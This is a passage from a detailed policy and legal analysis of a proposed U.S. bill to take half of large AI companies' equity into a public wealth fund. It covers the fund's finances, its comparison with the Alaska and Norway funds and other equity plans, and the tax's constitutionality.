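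Raising dividends would be expensive because private owners would receive as much as the Fund. For the Fund to get $350 billion, companies would have to pay out $700 billion. S&P 500 companies together paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024. The six companies in the table earned about $515 billion in profit in their last full financial years before Sanders introduced the bill, so the Fund would have received less than $260 billion even if they had paid out all of it.

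They also have other plans for the money. West (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend about $700 billion this year, as much as the dividends would take. The testimony cites a Morgan Stanley projection that big technology companies will spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 but generate only half that in cash. A company in that position already has to borrow, so to pay large dividends as well, it would have to borrow more, build fewer data centers or sell new stock, and selling new stock would trigger the additional tax.

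Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, calls AI companies "cash-hungry" and says Congress must answer several questions before creating such a fund, including how the government would earn income from its shares. The Commission could elect directors who favored higher dividends, but income for the public is not one of its five goals. One of those goals is financial solvency, which would often be a reason to keep the cash in the company.

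### May the Fund sell its shares?

Axios reported that the Fund is "prohibited from selling any of its underlying equities", and Roll Call read the bill the same way. But Bearer-Friend and Polcz write that the public's shares "could be regularly sold off" to raise revenue.

The clause in dispute provides that no payout "shall require the sale or other disposition of" the Fund's shares. It restricts payouts but doesn't forbid the Commission from selling shares for other reasons. Two other parts of the bill suggest that sales are allowed. One puts any "income or gain" from the shares into the Fund, and an owner normally receives a gain in cash only by selling. The other pays the Commission's costs from the Fund's "assets and income", an odd phrase if the assets could never be sold. Bearer-Friend and Polcz are therefore probably right that the Fund may sell its shares.

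Axios is still right that the bill doesn't explain where the 5% would come from. If Congress appropriated $350 billion and the Fund had $25 billion in cash, paying the full amount would require selling $325 billion in stock. The clause forbids that, so the Treasury could probably pay only the $25 billion.

The Commission might avoid the problem by selling $325 billion in stock during the year, before Congress appropriates the money, because the payout itself would then not require a sale. Opponents would answer that selling every year to meet an expected payout defeats a clause titled "Preservation of equity interests". A court could accept either argument. Congress could settle the matter by banning sales or allowing them up to a fixed annual amount.

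The stock market could probably absorb the sales. Selling $325 billion over a year comes to about $1.3 billion per trading day, and investors often trade more than $10 billion of Nvidia stock alone in a day. Shares in private companies would be much harder to sell.

The government's control would suffer more than its finances. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that, with such a large stake, the Fund could sell shares regularly without reducing its influence over the companies. That holds for a short time at most. If the Fund raised the whole 5% by selling 5% of its shares each year, and the companies neither issued nor bought back stock, its stake would shrink as follows:

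| Years of sales | The Fund's stake | Private turnout below which the Fund could outvote everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 47.5% | 90% |
| 5 | 38.7% | 63% |
| 10 | 29.9% | 43% |
| 20 | 17.9% | 22% |

After one year, the Fund would usually still win votes at a company with scattered shareholders, but it would no longer have a guaranteed veto because a few private owners voting together could outvote it. After ten years, it would need other shareholders' support to win most contested votes.

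The Fund could sell shares each year and still grow in value. If share prices rose by 7% a year, a $7 trillion fund that sold 5% of its shares would be worth slightly more at the end of the year. But it would own a smaller part of the companies, so the public usually could not have both a steady income from sales and a permanent half of the votes.

The Fund could sell shares and still keep its 50% stake when a company buys back its own stock. Nvidia spent about $40 billion on buybacks in the year to January 2026, roughly forty times its dividend. If the Fund had sold half of those shares, it would have received about $20 billion and still owned half of the company. This would be the best way to raise cash without losing control, but it depends on companies having money to spare. New share issues would also slow the decline in the Fund's stake, because the Fund would receive a matching share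 for each one, but they would not bring the stake back to 50%.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz mention borrowing against the shares as another source of money. A loan would not be a sale, but the lender could take the shares if the government failed to repay. The bill does not expressly allow the Commission to borrow. If the government borrowed to make the payments, it would still owe the debt even if the shares became worthless.

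### Can the public lose money?

Sanders told the Associated Press that the public would lose nothing "even if there is a bust in the bubble". The government would not lose any purchase money, since it would have paid none, but it could lose the income that Congress and the public had come to rely on.

If share prices fell by 50% and stayed at that level for a full fiscal year, the 5% payout would drop from $350 billion to $175 billion, and the payment per person from about $1,020 to $510. A family of four would receive about $2,050 less than the year before. If Congress had used the money for housing or health care instead, it would have to cut those programs, raise taxes or borrow.

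A fall of that size has happened before. The Congressional Research Service notes that booms in canals, railways and internet companies all ended in market corrections. The Nasdaq index, which includes many technology companies, fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. A 78% fall would leave the Fund with about $1.5 trillion and cut the payment to about $225.

The Fund would protect people better against losing work to AI than against a slump in the AI industry. If AI replaced many workers and made its owners rich, the shares would probably be valuable just when people needed the payments. If AI disappointed investors instead, the payments would fall, possibly while people were losing their jobs in a recession. The Congressional Research Service reports concerns that slow returns on AI investment could raise the risk of one.

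The Treasury would also lose some tax revenue from the start. Private shareholders pay tax on dividends and on profits from selling stock, but the Fund would not. When half of a company's dividends went to the Fund, the government would gain those dividends but lose the tax that private owners would have paid on them. The gain would be much larger than the loss.

### Would the ban on bailouts hold?

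The bill would bar the government from using the Fund to help a covered company or any other firm that is insolvent, or to keep such a firm from failing. The ban would also cover indirect help "for the benefit of" the company, such as paying its largest creditor.

The bill bars the Fund from giving financial help to "any applicable AI company" or "other firm that is insolvent", and "insolvent" could describe both or only the other firms. If it describes only the other firms, the Fund could never give financial help to any covered company, even a profitable one. That might stop it from buying new shares in a company that wanted to expand.

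The larger gap is that the ban applies only to the Fund, so Congress could still lend a struggling developer money from general taxes, or an agency could give it a generous contract. A later Congress could also repeal the ban. Kimball (2026) warns in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that the plan would give the government an incentive to make sure the companies never fail.

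A simple example supports that concern. Suppose a developer will collapse without $50 billion but would be worth $400 billion if it recovered. The Fund's half would be worth nothing after a collapse but could be worth $200 billion after a rescue. Congress might see a $50 billion grant as a good investment for the public, even though private shareholders would gain as much as the Fund without contributing anything. Members would also know that a collapse would reduce their voters' payments.

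The government has rescued companies after disclaiming responsibility for them. Before 2008, the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had to state on their securities that the United States did not guarantee them. When both came close to failing that September, the Treasury promised to support them and eventually put in about $191 billion. The government owned no shares in either company beforehand, but it stepped in because they were important to the housing market. Owning half of a failing AI company would give the government another reason to save it.

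## How does the design differ from existing funds and rival plans?

Alaska and Norway built their public funds from oil money and invested it across many industries. Sanders's fund would hold shares only in AI companies, which would have to hand them over. The other plans for a public stake in AI are voluntary, smaller and much less detailed. As of early December 2026, there was no public record of any leading AI developer agreeing to give the government shares.

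| Plan | Source of the assets | Must companies take part? | Do the public's shares carry votes? | Spread of holdings | Payouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | New shares, taken as a tax | Yes | Yes, half of them | AI businesses | Up to 5% of a one-year average, if Congress appropriates it |
| Alaska Permanent Fund | State oil and mineral income | Yes, if they drill on state land | Yes, in small holdings | Stocks, bonds, property and private companies | Up to 5% of a five-year average |
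| Norway's oil fund | Oil taxes and state oil holdings | Yes, if they produce oil | Yes, up to 10% of a company | Thousands of companies, plus bonds and property | About 3% a year, to the national budget |
| Federal stake in Intel | A purchase with grant money | No | Yes, but mostly cast with the board | One company | No set rule |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Undecided, perhaps donated shares | No | Undecided | AI companies and the wider economy | Payments to citizens, with no formula |

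### Who owned the oil?

Alaska's constitution requires the state to put at least a quarter of its income from oil and mineral leases into the Permanent Fund, which Schena values at $91 billion. Norway's fund is worth roughly $2 trillion, according to an article from the Hoover Institution, a policy research center at Stanford. The Norwegian fund's money comes from taxes on oil companies, the state's own shares of oil fields, and dividends from the state-controlled oil company Equinor.

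Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute sees Sanders's plan as a departure from both models. Leddy reports his point that those governments already owned or controlled the resources that produced the revenue. The Hoover Institution article adds that AI is not a natural resource, because its value depends on private firms continuing to innovate.

Sanders's reply is the one in the bill's findings: AI rests on a public resource too, the "collective knowledge of humanity".

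Norway takes 78% of oil companies' profits in tax, and the companies have no more choice about it than AI companies would have under the bill. But the Norwegian state legally owns the oil under its seabed, while no American law gives the public ownership of the books and computer code that AI developers train on. Individual authors hold the rights to much of that material. Sanders's argument therefore supports some payment for using it better than it supports a claim to own the companies.

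Oil also stays where it is if an investor leaves, while an AI company can start in another country. Norway reduces the risk of driving investors away by sharing their costs. An oil company that spends $100 million on a new field can deduct that spending, which eventually cuts its tax bill by about $78 million if it has enough taxable profit. Sanders's bill has no such feature, and its matching shares would make raising money more expensive.

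### One industry or many

Norway's fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares and may not hold more than 10% of the votes in any one company. Part of the fund's purpose is to make the country less dependent on oil, and in 2019 the government decided that the fund should sell its shares in companies that only explore for and produce oil and gas.

Sanders's fund would start with all its holdings in one industry, and the bill doesn't require the Commission to diversify. If AI shares fell by half, the Fund would lose half its value, while a fund with a fifth of its money in AI would lose 10% if its other investments held steady.

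The Fund's holdings are concentrated in AI companies because Sanders wants the public to have a say in how those companies are run. An owner with 1.5% of a company can vote against its management but can't stop a merger. If the Fund sold AI shares to diversify, its payments would be safer, but the public would lose some of its votes.

### What the oil funds pay out

Alaska's legislature may withdraw up to 5% of the Permanent Fund's average value over five years. It uses the money for the state budget and the yearly dividend, which Schena puts at $1,200 for 2026. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court held that the legislature must appropriate the dividend each year and that the governor can veto it. Payments from Sanders's fund would work the same way. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* is therefore out of date when it describes Alaskan law as "guaranteeing"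 a payout to anyone who has lived in the state for at least 12 months.

Alaska's experience suggests that the $1,000 payment Sanders expects would be hard to protect in Congress. The Permanent Fund holds about $123,000 for each resident, six times what a $7 trillion fund would hold for each American. Yet its dividend is only slightly larger than $1,000, because about a fifth of the money withdrawn from the fund goes to dividends and most of the rest pays for state services. Sanders's payment would use the entire 5% withdrawal.

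Norway's government spends about 3% of its fund a year through the national budget rather than sending checks to individuals. The 3% is a guideline that lawmakers can exceed in a recession, though Reason calls it a restriction on them. It is an estimate of what the fund can earn after inflation over the long run, so spending that much should leave the fund's buying power intact. A fund that paid out 5% would need its AI shares to earn 5% after inflation to keep its buying power. At Norway's rate, a $7 trillion fund would pay about $614 a person.

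### Stakes the government already holds

The federal government has made 30 deals for stakes in companies since January 2025, worth $27 billion in total, according to Schena. That is less than 0.5% of what Sanders expects his fund to hold. Separate agencies arranged the deals company by company, and any income goes to the government but is not set aside for a specific purpose.

Intel is the largest example. In August 2025 the government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for new shares in the struggling chipmaker, equal to about 10% of the company. The money was left over from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories, so the deal needed no new appropriation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. The new shares diluted Intel's other owners, as the bill's tax would dilute the owners of the companies it covers, but Intel was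 paid for them. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

The U.S. Steel deal works almost the opposite way. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the government received a single "golden share". The share carries no claim on profits, but it lets the President veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or shifting production abroad.

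Other governments buy AI stakes instead of taxing companies to get them. The Congressional Research Service cites a £500 million British fund launched in 2026 to support domestic AI start-ups, and Chinese state investments that often come with rights over company decisions.

### OpenAI's fund and the 5% stake

OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in April 2026. According to The Decoder, the fund would invest in both AI companies and the broader economy, and give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Its holdings would be spread more like those of Norway's fund than those of Sanders's. The proposal leaves open who would supply the money, and OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

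In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was in private talks that might give the government 5% of the company, and that it wanted other AI developers to give similar stakes. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the discussions as very preliminary. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part, according to Tom's Hardware.

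Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* calculates that the stake would have been worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. That is about $125 for each American. Paying out 5% of it a year would give each person about $6. If every business in Sanders's $14 trillion estimate gave up 5%, the same payout rule would give each person about $100 a year, a tenth of what his bill could pay.

Axios mentioned Trump accounts, a new kind of investment account for children, as one possible place for the shares. Congress would probably have to change the law first, because these accounts can currently hold only index funds. Millions of account holders would also be unlikely to vote together, whereas the Commission could cast half of a company's votes at once.

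### Anthropic's conditional support

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) includes national sovereign wealth funds among nine categories of ideas for further study, and says the ideas don't necessarily represent the company's policy. Sanders overstated Anthropic's position when he said it had called for such funds.

The company went further in June 2026. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* ties its recommendations to the level of unemployment:

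- **About 5%.** More people could open capital accounts, and the accounts could hold a wider range of assets. Other measures include training grants and wage insurance.
- **About 10%.** Expanded unemployment insurance would come first.
- **Unprecedented levels.** The government would need new taxes and new ways to share the revenue, which might include a basic income, a sovereign wealth fund or shared equity.

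Anthropic says it is less certain about the last group. That month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested funding a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). Either tax could raise money without making the government an owner.

Anthropic's plan differs from Sanders's bill mainly in timing. The Congressional Research Service found no evidence of widespread job losses from AI as of July 2026, so Anthropic's plan would not yet call for a fund. Sanders's tax would start 90 days after enactment, whatever the unemployment rate. Waiting avoids a drastic measure that may prove unnecessary, but a government that waits misses the growth in the AI companies' value in the meantime, and might find the tax harder to pass once their owners are much richer.

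### What the White House has discussed

In February 2025, President Trump ordered officials to plan a national sovereign wealth fund. The order didn't mention AI as a reason, and little has come of it. DeHaven notes that no formal fund exists and that an executive order can't create one.

Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had been privately pitching a government stake in AI to administration officials well before Sanders published his plan. On 5 June 2026, four days after Sanders's essay, Trump told reporters that such a stake would be almost "a partnership with the American public" (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026). Trump named no percentage, but Fortune (2026) cited industry estimates of a stake of 1% to 5%, which companies would donate.

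Vice President JD Vance said later that month that Trump supported giving Americans a stake. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* took this to mean a controlling stake in every American AI company, but it quotes no remark from Vance that mentions one. Vance objected to Sanders's yearly payments because he thinks redistribution makes poor people subservient to the rich. He prefers "pre-distribution", which generally means giving people assets or bargaining power at the start instead of taxing and redistributing income afterward. Sanders's bill would do some of both, since the public would own shares before it received any cash.

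The Congressional Research Service found that the White House had published no details of an equity plan by July. On 29 September, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The one-page accord is voluntary and leaves safety decisions with the companies. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) lists its four recommendations: internal safety controls, a dedicated team to run them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Neither this account nor *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions equity.

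### A tax or a deal?

Bearer-Friend and Polcz call company-by-company agreements a form of corruption, in which AI companies would offer shares to delay regulation. They argue that the government would be giving something up even if the shares looked free, and that the public might never learn what. Zuckerman (*Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, 2026) similarly suggests that the companies may be seeking insurance against regulation.

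No agreement exists yet, so nobody can show what a company got for its shares. Axios pointed out that even a 5% stake would create a conflict between owning a company and regulating it. The bill's stake would be ten times as large, but a company paying a tax would have no reason to expect a favor in return.

The two professors also expect private negotiations to produce non-voting shares or revenue-sharing contracts, which this administration or the next could cancel without asking the public. Undoing the tax would take an act of Congress, but the bill probably allows the Commission to sell the fund's shares without a vote in Congress.

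Bearer-Friend and Polcz's last argument is that a law would serve the companies' own interests because it would be more predictable than relying on relations with officials. They say federal directives forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline abruptly. A law with clear terms would be more predictable, but this bill leaves many companies unsure whether they owe anything.

A tax would also solve a problem with voluntary plans, which give each company a reason to wait for the others. If OpenAI gave away 5% and Google gave nothing, only OpenAI's owners would bear the cost.

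One argument for a smaller stake is that owners who give up 5% keep 95% of any future gain, so they have nearly as much reason to invest as before. The Hoover Institution article warns that targeting AI companies could reduce investment, slow innovation or push activity abroad. It doesn't estimate how large these effects would be or what size of stake would make them serious.

Shares without votes would avoid many political disputes. Norway's fund is well run and has small holdings, but Norwegian politicians still argue over which companies it should own and how it should vote. Americans had a similar debate in the 1930s. The Hoover Institution article recounts how Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who supported Social Security, feared that investing its reserves in private companies would give Washington too much power. Congress limited the reserves to government bonds. Without votes, the government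 could use its stake to pay people but not to stop a dangerous A.I. release, so it would still need safety rules.

Voluntary stakes also have a practical advantage, because a company that agrees to give up shares is unlikely to sue. Some on the left defend them too. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue that critics of the government's deals overlook their "civic dividends".

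Congress could also require companies to hand over a smaller stake. A 10% tax paid in non-voting shares would apply to every covered company on the same public terms and leave private owners in control. If Sanders's estimate of the companies' value is right, the fund would hold $1.4 trillion and could pay each person about $205 a year.

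## Would the tax be constitutional?

The tax would probably be unconstitutional in its present form, although no court has ruled on a federal tax paid in a company's own shares. Opponents could argue that the government would be seizing private property, for which it must pay, or that the tax is a tax on property, which Congress would have to divide among the states by population. Either argument would defeat the initial tax if a court accepted it.

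### What the word "tax" changes

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government may not take private property for public use "without just compensation", which normally means its market value. If the Army takes a farm for a base, for example, it must pay the farmer. The Constitution separately lets Congress tax without compensating the taxpayer, and both rules are settled.

If courts treated the AI tax as a taking, the federal government would owe about $7 trillion for a $7 trillion stake, roughly what it spent in fiscal year 2025.

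Congress's name for a charge also doesn't settle whether it is a tax under the Constitution. In *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture* (1922), the Supreme Court struck down a "tax" on companies that employed children because it was really a penalty. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court upheld a health insurance "penalty" as a tax.

The line between a tax and a taking is much less clear. Glogower's *The Constitutional Limits to the Taxing Power* (2024) draws three signs of a taking from the cases: the charge falls on a particular owner, applies to a particular piece of property, or serves a particular public project. The bill looks like a tax under the first and third signs, because it covers any company that meets general criteria and the money could go to a wide range of public needs. It looks more like a taking under the second, because each company must give up a specific asset, its own equity.

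### Somin's takings argument

On 5 June 2026, Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, responded to Sanders's New York Times essay and argued against the plan in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy. The bill's text came out 13 days later, so the post doesn't cover the rule on newly issued shares or the decision to call the levy an excise.

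Somin begins with a joint essay by Richard Epstein and Eduardo Peñalver, two property scholars who usually disagree. They wrote that the government must pay at least when it engages in "outright confiscation". Somin argues that stock is private property and that taking half of it is confiscation, just as taking half of a house would be. He cites *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), in which the Supreme Court held that a New York law forcing a landlord to accept a cable box on her roof was a taking, even though the box took up very little space.

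He also argues that calling the levy a tax makes no difference, because otherwise the government could take over a home by calling the seizure a tax payable in land-use rights. An ordinary tax leaves owners in control of what they keep, whereas Sanders openly wants control of the companies.

Somin is right that the label can't settle the question, but neither can the authorities he cites. *Loretto* did not involve a tax, and the joint essay leaves open which levies count as confiscation. In a 2004 article that Glogower discusses, Peñalver also argued that the government should not have to pay compensation for a regulation it could easily have written as a lawful tax. That view could help the bill's supporters if a cash tax of the same size would be lawful.

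### Do new shares make a difference?

Bearer-Friend and Polcz answered part of this argument in 2025, before Somin made it. They wrote that when a company issues new shares, its owners keep every share they had, and each one is merely worth less. The company would also keep all its cash, chips and patents.

But issuing new shares would work much like a law that made the federal government half owner of every large house. A family could go on living in its house, but the government would get half the price when the family sold and an equal say in whether to sell. A court would probably call that a taking, even though the government's half interest did not exist as separate property until the law created it.

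The distinction could still matter because courts treat taking property differently from reducing its value. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court said that a limit on raisin sales might cost a farmer as much as a seizure of raisins, but that the Constitution "is concerned with means as well as ends". The government must always pay for property it seizes, but when a regulation reduces property's value, judges decide whether payment is due by weighing the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action.

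Supporters would want the more flexible test and would argue that dilution only reduces the value of what shareholders own. Opponents have the stronger argument, because a regulation doesn't usually leave the government holding an asset, whereas this tax would give it stock that it could vote and probably sell.

### Oyster shells and raisins

Bearer-Friend and Polcz's main defense is that governments have long collected taxes in goods as well as money. After the bill was introduced, they wrote that a tax paid in stock "readily fits" *Leonard & Leonard v. Earle* (1929), a U.S. Supreme Court case about oyster shells.

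Maryland's oyster beds were running out, and experts advised the state to return empty shells to them so that young oysters had something to grow on. A 1927 law therefore required every oyster packer to buy a $25 license and give the state 10% of its empty shells, or their cash value if the state preferred. A firm that had packed 50,000 bushels the previous season offered the $25 but refused to give up the shells, calling the demand a taking.

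The Court ruled for Maryland. The packers accepted that the state could tax them in money, and the Court reasoned that the state could collect 10% of the shells instead because the result for the packer was "not materially different". It called shells "ordinary articles of commerce", which packers wanted only because they could sell them. It also noted that the shells were worth little and that the program would help the packers themselves.

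The government lost the raisin case. A federal program required growers to hand over part of their crop, free of charge, to keep prices stable. The Horne family refused, and the government fined them about $480,000 for the missing raisins plus a penalty of just over $200,000. Eight of the nine justices agreed that the demand was a taking. The government had argued that growers could avoid the demand by selling their grapes for wine, but the Court held that the government couldn't make them give up part of their crop as a condition of selling the rest.

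| | Oyster shells (1929) | Raisins (2015) | The AI tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the demand | Maryland | Federal government | Federal government |
| Legal form | Tax on a licensed business | Market regulation | Excise tax |
| Amount | 10% of the shells | 47% of the crop one year, 30% the next | Half of the company |
| Could the government accept money instead? | Yes | No, though it fined those who refused | No |
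| Did the property carry control of a business? | No | No | Yes |
| Result | Lawful | Taking | No ruling |

The two professors' blog post relies on the 1929 oyster-shell case without mentioning *Horne*, which narrowed it. Chief Justice Roberts wrote in *Horne* that raisins "are not like oysters", which were public property under Maryland law until the state let somebody take them. The 1929 opinion rested on the state's power to tax and did not give this reason. Echeverria and Blumm, in an article also titled *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, think there were several good grounds for deciding the raisin case the other way. But lower courts must follow the majority's reading of the 1929 case.

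Supporters might answer by citing the bill's findings, which describe AI as "a public resource", much as Maryland described its oysters. The comparison is weak because Maryland owned the oysters before any packer bought them. Congress can't become the owner of an existing company by declaring that its product came from public knowledge.

The better answer for supporters is that the two programs differ in legal form. The bill imposes a tax, whereas the raisin program was a market regulation that the government did not defend as a tax. *Horne* therefore doesn't overrule the principle that a government may collect a genuine tax in goods.

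It is less certain that this principle extends to Congress, because the 1929 opinion quoted older authorities on the states' power to collect taxes in produce or bullion. Opponents would certainly quote Roberts's statement in *NFIB* that the federal taxing power is limited to making a person "pay money into the Federal Treasury, no more". That statement is not a ruling on payment in goods, which the case did not involve. Roberts was contrasting a tax with a direct order to buy insurance.

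### Is stock as good as cash?

Bearer-Friend and Polcz think the greatest difficulty is whether shares are "fungible", meaning interchangeable, like dollar bills. On one reading of a 1998 Supreme Court case, a general demand for fungible property is a tax, and a demand for a specific item is a taking. The professors note that financial markets often treat publicly traded stock as equivalent to cash, but acknowledge that no court has tested the idea.

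The comparison between stock and cash would work best for an ordinary Nvidia share, which anyone can sell in seconds, and badly for shares in a private company or founders' shares with ten votes each. The bill also undermines the comparison by not letting a company pay $50 billion in cash instead of $50 billion in shares. Unlike cash, the shares would give the government votes.

The professors separate the form of payment from the way the government calculates the debt. Courts have long allowed payment in property. In *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023), for example, the Supreme Court accepted that a county could seize and sell a home to collect unpaid taxes, but held that it couldn't keep more than the owner owed. That limit depends on a debt measured in dollars. The AI tax has no dollar amount, because a company owes enough shares to give the government half of its stock. The professors call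 the lack of a dollar amount the largest constitutional question about taxes in kind.

Congress could reduce the constitutional risk by setting the tax in dollars and letting companies choose how to pay, which would bring the tax closer to Maryland's law. But a company worth $100 billion could rarely raise $50 billion in cash, and the government would no longer be guaranteed half of the votes.

A government share in a company can closely resemble an ordinary tax in its economic effect. Avi-Yonah recounts an older proposal by Dean Baker, an economist who opposes Sanders's bill, to replace the 21% corporate income tax with government ownership of 21% of each company. If a company earned $10 billion, the government's claim would be $2.1 billion either way. The income tax isn't considered a taking, but *Horne* shows that two measures with the same cost can have different legal results.

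### Direct tax or excise?

A court could decide that the levy is a genuine tax and still strike it down. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court described direct taxes as those on persons or property and indirect taxes as those on activities or transactions. An indirect tax, such as an excise, only has to follow the same rules in every state. Congress must divide a direct tax among the states by population, so that it raises the same amount per resident in each state, as the Federalist Society's *Moore v. United States and the Uncertainty About “Direct” and “Indirect” Taxes* (2024) explains.

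The Supreme Court considered this problem in 1796, in a case about a federal tax on carriages. Justice Samuel Chase imagined two states with equal populations, one with ten times as many carriages as the other. To raise the same sum from each, Congress would have to charge $80 a carriage in the state with fewer carriages and $8 in the other. The Court held that the carriage tax was not direct, partly because dividing it among the states by population would be so unfair.

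AI companies are spread even less evenly across the states than carriages were. Raising $7 trillion in proportion to population would require about $20,500 per resident from every state. West Virginia, which has no large AI company, would owe about $36 billion. California would owe about $805 billion, only 7% of the value of four companies based there: Nvidia, Alphabet, Meta and Broadcom. The bill requires 50% from every company, so it couldn't meet these quotas. It also has no rule for which state a company's shares belong to.

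That gave the drafters good reason to call the levy an "excise tax on systemically important AI activity". But the operative sentence in the Senate bill imposes the tax "on any applicable AI company". A company has to be in the AI business to owe the initial tax, but it doesn't have to train a model or make a sale on any particular day. The amount depends on the company's equity, not on how much AI work it does.

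Supporters would rely on *Flint v. Stone Tracy* (1911), in which the Supreme Court upheld a 1% tax on corporations' net income above $5,000. The Court treated the tax as an excise on doing business as a corporation, with income only as its measure. By the same reasoning, the AI tax could be an excise on doing AI business, with equity as the measure. Under a 1918 law, corporations also paid an excise of 0.1% of the value of their stock for the right to do business. Sanders's tax would take 50%, a share 500 times as large, and would take the stock itself.

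Opponents would point to *Pollock v. Farmers' Loan & Trust* (1895), in which the Court looked past the form of an income tax and treated a tax on rent from land as a tax on the land itself, which Congress had to divide among the states by population. The Sixteenth Amendment reversed that result for income taxes in 1913, and *Moore* rejected *Pollock*'s reasoning about income. Neither change clearly protects Sanders's tax, because it would take half of a company's equity, and equity isn't income.

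In *Moore*, the Supreme Court upheld a one-time tax on the undistributed earnings of foreign companies. In a footnote quoted on The Volokh Conspiracy, the Court said it was not addressing "taxes on holdings, wealth, or net worth", so the decision doesn't settle whether a tax like this one is constitutional.

Scholars disagree about how far judges should look behind the form of a tax:

- **In favor of the excise label.** Brooks and Gamage (2021), in *The Indirect Tax Canon, Apportionment, and Drafting a Constitutional Wealth Tax*, argue that courts should accept any reasonable form that Congress chooses. Both advised Sanders on his earlier wealth tax. Glogower wants the Court to return to the narrow meaning of "direct" that it used before *Pollock*. He argues that the rule began as a vague compromise over slavery and representation, and was never meant to be a major limit on taxation.
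- **Against it.** Daniel Hemel and Rebecca Kysar, whom Brooks and Gamage quote, warned in 2019 that Sanders's wealth tax would "run headlong into more than two centuries of precedent". Some originalists go further and treat a tax as direct whenever it applies to a taxpayer without any transaction. The initial tax would fail that test.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz think their own proposal could count as an excise, but they concede that courts would probably view its economic effect as that of a property tax.

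The additional tax is easier to defend here. It applies only when a company issues stock, which is a transaction, and Congress already taxes stock buybacks as an excise. It could still be a taking, because the company would have to give the government free shares.

Brooks and Gamage recommend that a wealth tax include a backup plan in case the Supreme Court rules that it is a direct tax. Their model is a 1798 law that taxed houses and enslaved people at set rates, then taxed land in each state to raise the rest of that state's quota. Sanders's bill has no backup plan, and it would be hard to write one for a tax on AI companies, since West Virginia would have to raise its $36 billion share by taxing something else.

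### Do the size and the narrow target matter?

A high rate does not by itself make a tax unconstitutional. The top income tax rate reached 94% during the Second World War. In *United States v. Kahriger* (1953), the Court upheld a tax on illegal gambling and said a tax could be valid even if it had a "crushing effect" on a business. The Court has reserved the power to strike down a tax so arbitrary that it amounts to confiscation, but has rarely used it against Congress.

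The levy's size could still influence a judge deciding whether it was really a tax. In the child labor case, the Court said that a tax can become so punitive that it is no longer a tax. Opponents could cite the accusation of theft in the bill's findings as evidence that the levy was meant to punish.

Congress may also tax one industry and not another if it has a rational reason. *Flint* upheld a tax that applied to corporations but not partnerships, and Sanders's bill covers both. The bill's $200 million threshold is harder to justify under a theory by the law professor Eric Kades, which Glogower describes. Kades would treat a levy as a taking if the burden jumped sharply from one taxpayer to the next, as it does at the threshold. Courts have not adopted his test and usually accept sharp cutoffs in tax law.

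### Who could sue, and when?

The Congressional Research Service says that covered companies or their shareholders may challenge the bill if it becomes law, but it does not predict who would win.

A federal law, the Anti-Injunction Act, blocks most lawsuits to stop the collection of a tax, so a taxpayer normally has to pay first and sue for a refund. In *NFIB*, the Court held that the name Congress gives a payment matters in deciding whether that law applies, even though it doesn't settle the constitutional question. Calling the levy a tax could therefore delay a challenge until the government already held half the votes. The government might then elect directors who would drop the company's case.

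Courts make some exceptions, such as when a taxpayer has no other way to bring a claim. Shareholders have also gotten around the problem by suing their own companies to stop them from paying, as in *Pollock* and *Flint*. It is unclear whether a court would allow that today. After the government took 79.9% of the insurer AIG in exchange for a rescue loan in 2008, an appeals court dismissed shareholders' claims over the dilution because the claims belonged to the company. The court did not decide whether the government had taken the shareholders' property.

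Avi-Yonah's article on the plan did not address whether it was constitutional. He called the professors' proposal "a good beginning" but suggested that AI might need stronger controls, such as regulating the companies like public utilities. Regulation might be safer in court because rules on prices and services would leave the shares with their owners, so judges would probably apply the more flexible test for regulations. A compulsory golden share could still be a taking, but the government might owe much less for it than for half a company.

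A ruling against the tax might not invalidate the rest of the bill. Under the tax code, if one provision is invalid, the others stand. But the required split of each company is outside the code, and the bill has no similar rule of its own. A court might strike down the split too, since its stated purpose is to limit what the government receives. If the court left the split in place, Amazon would have to give up its AI business even though the government could not take any shares in it.
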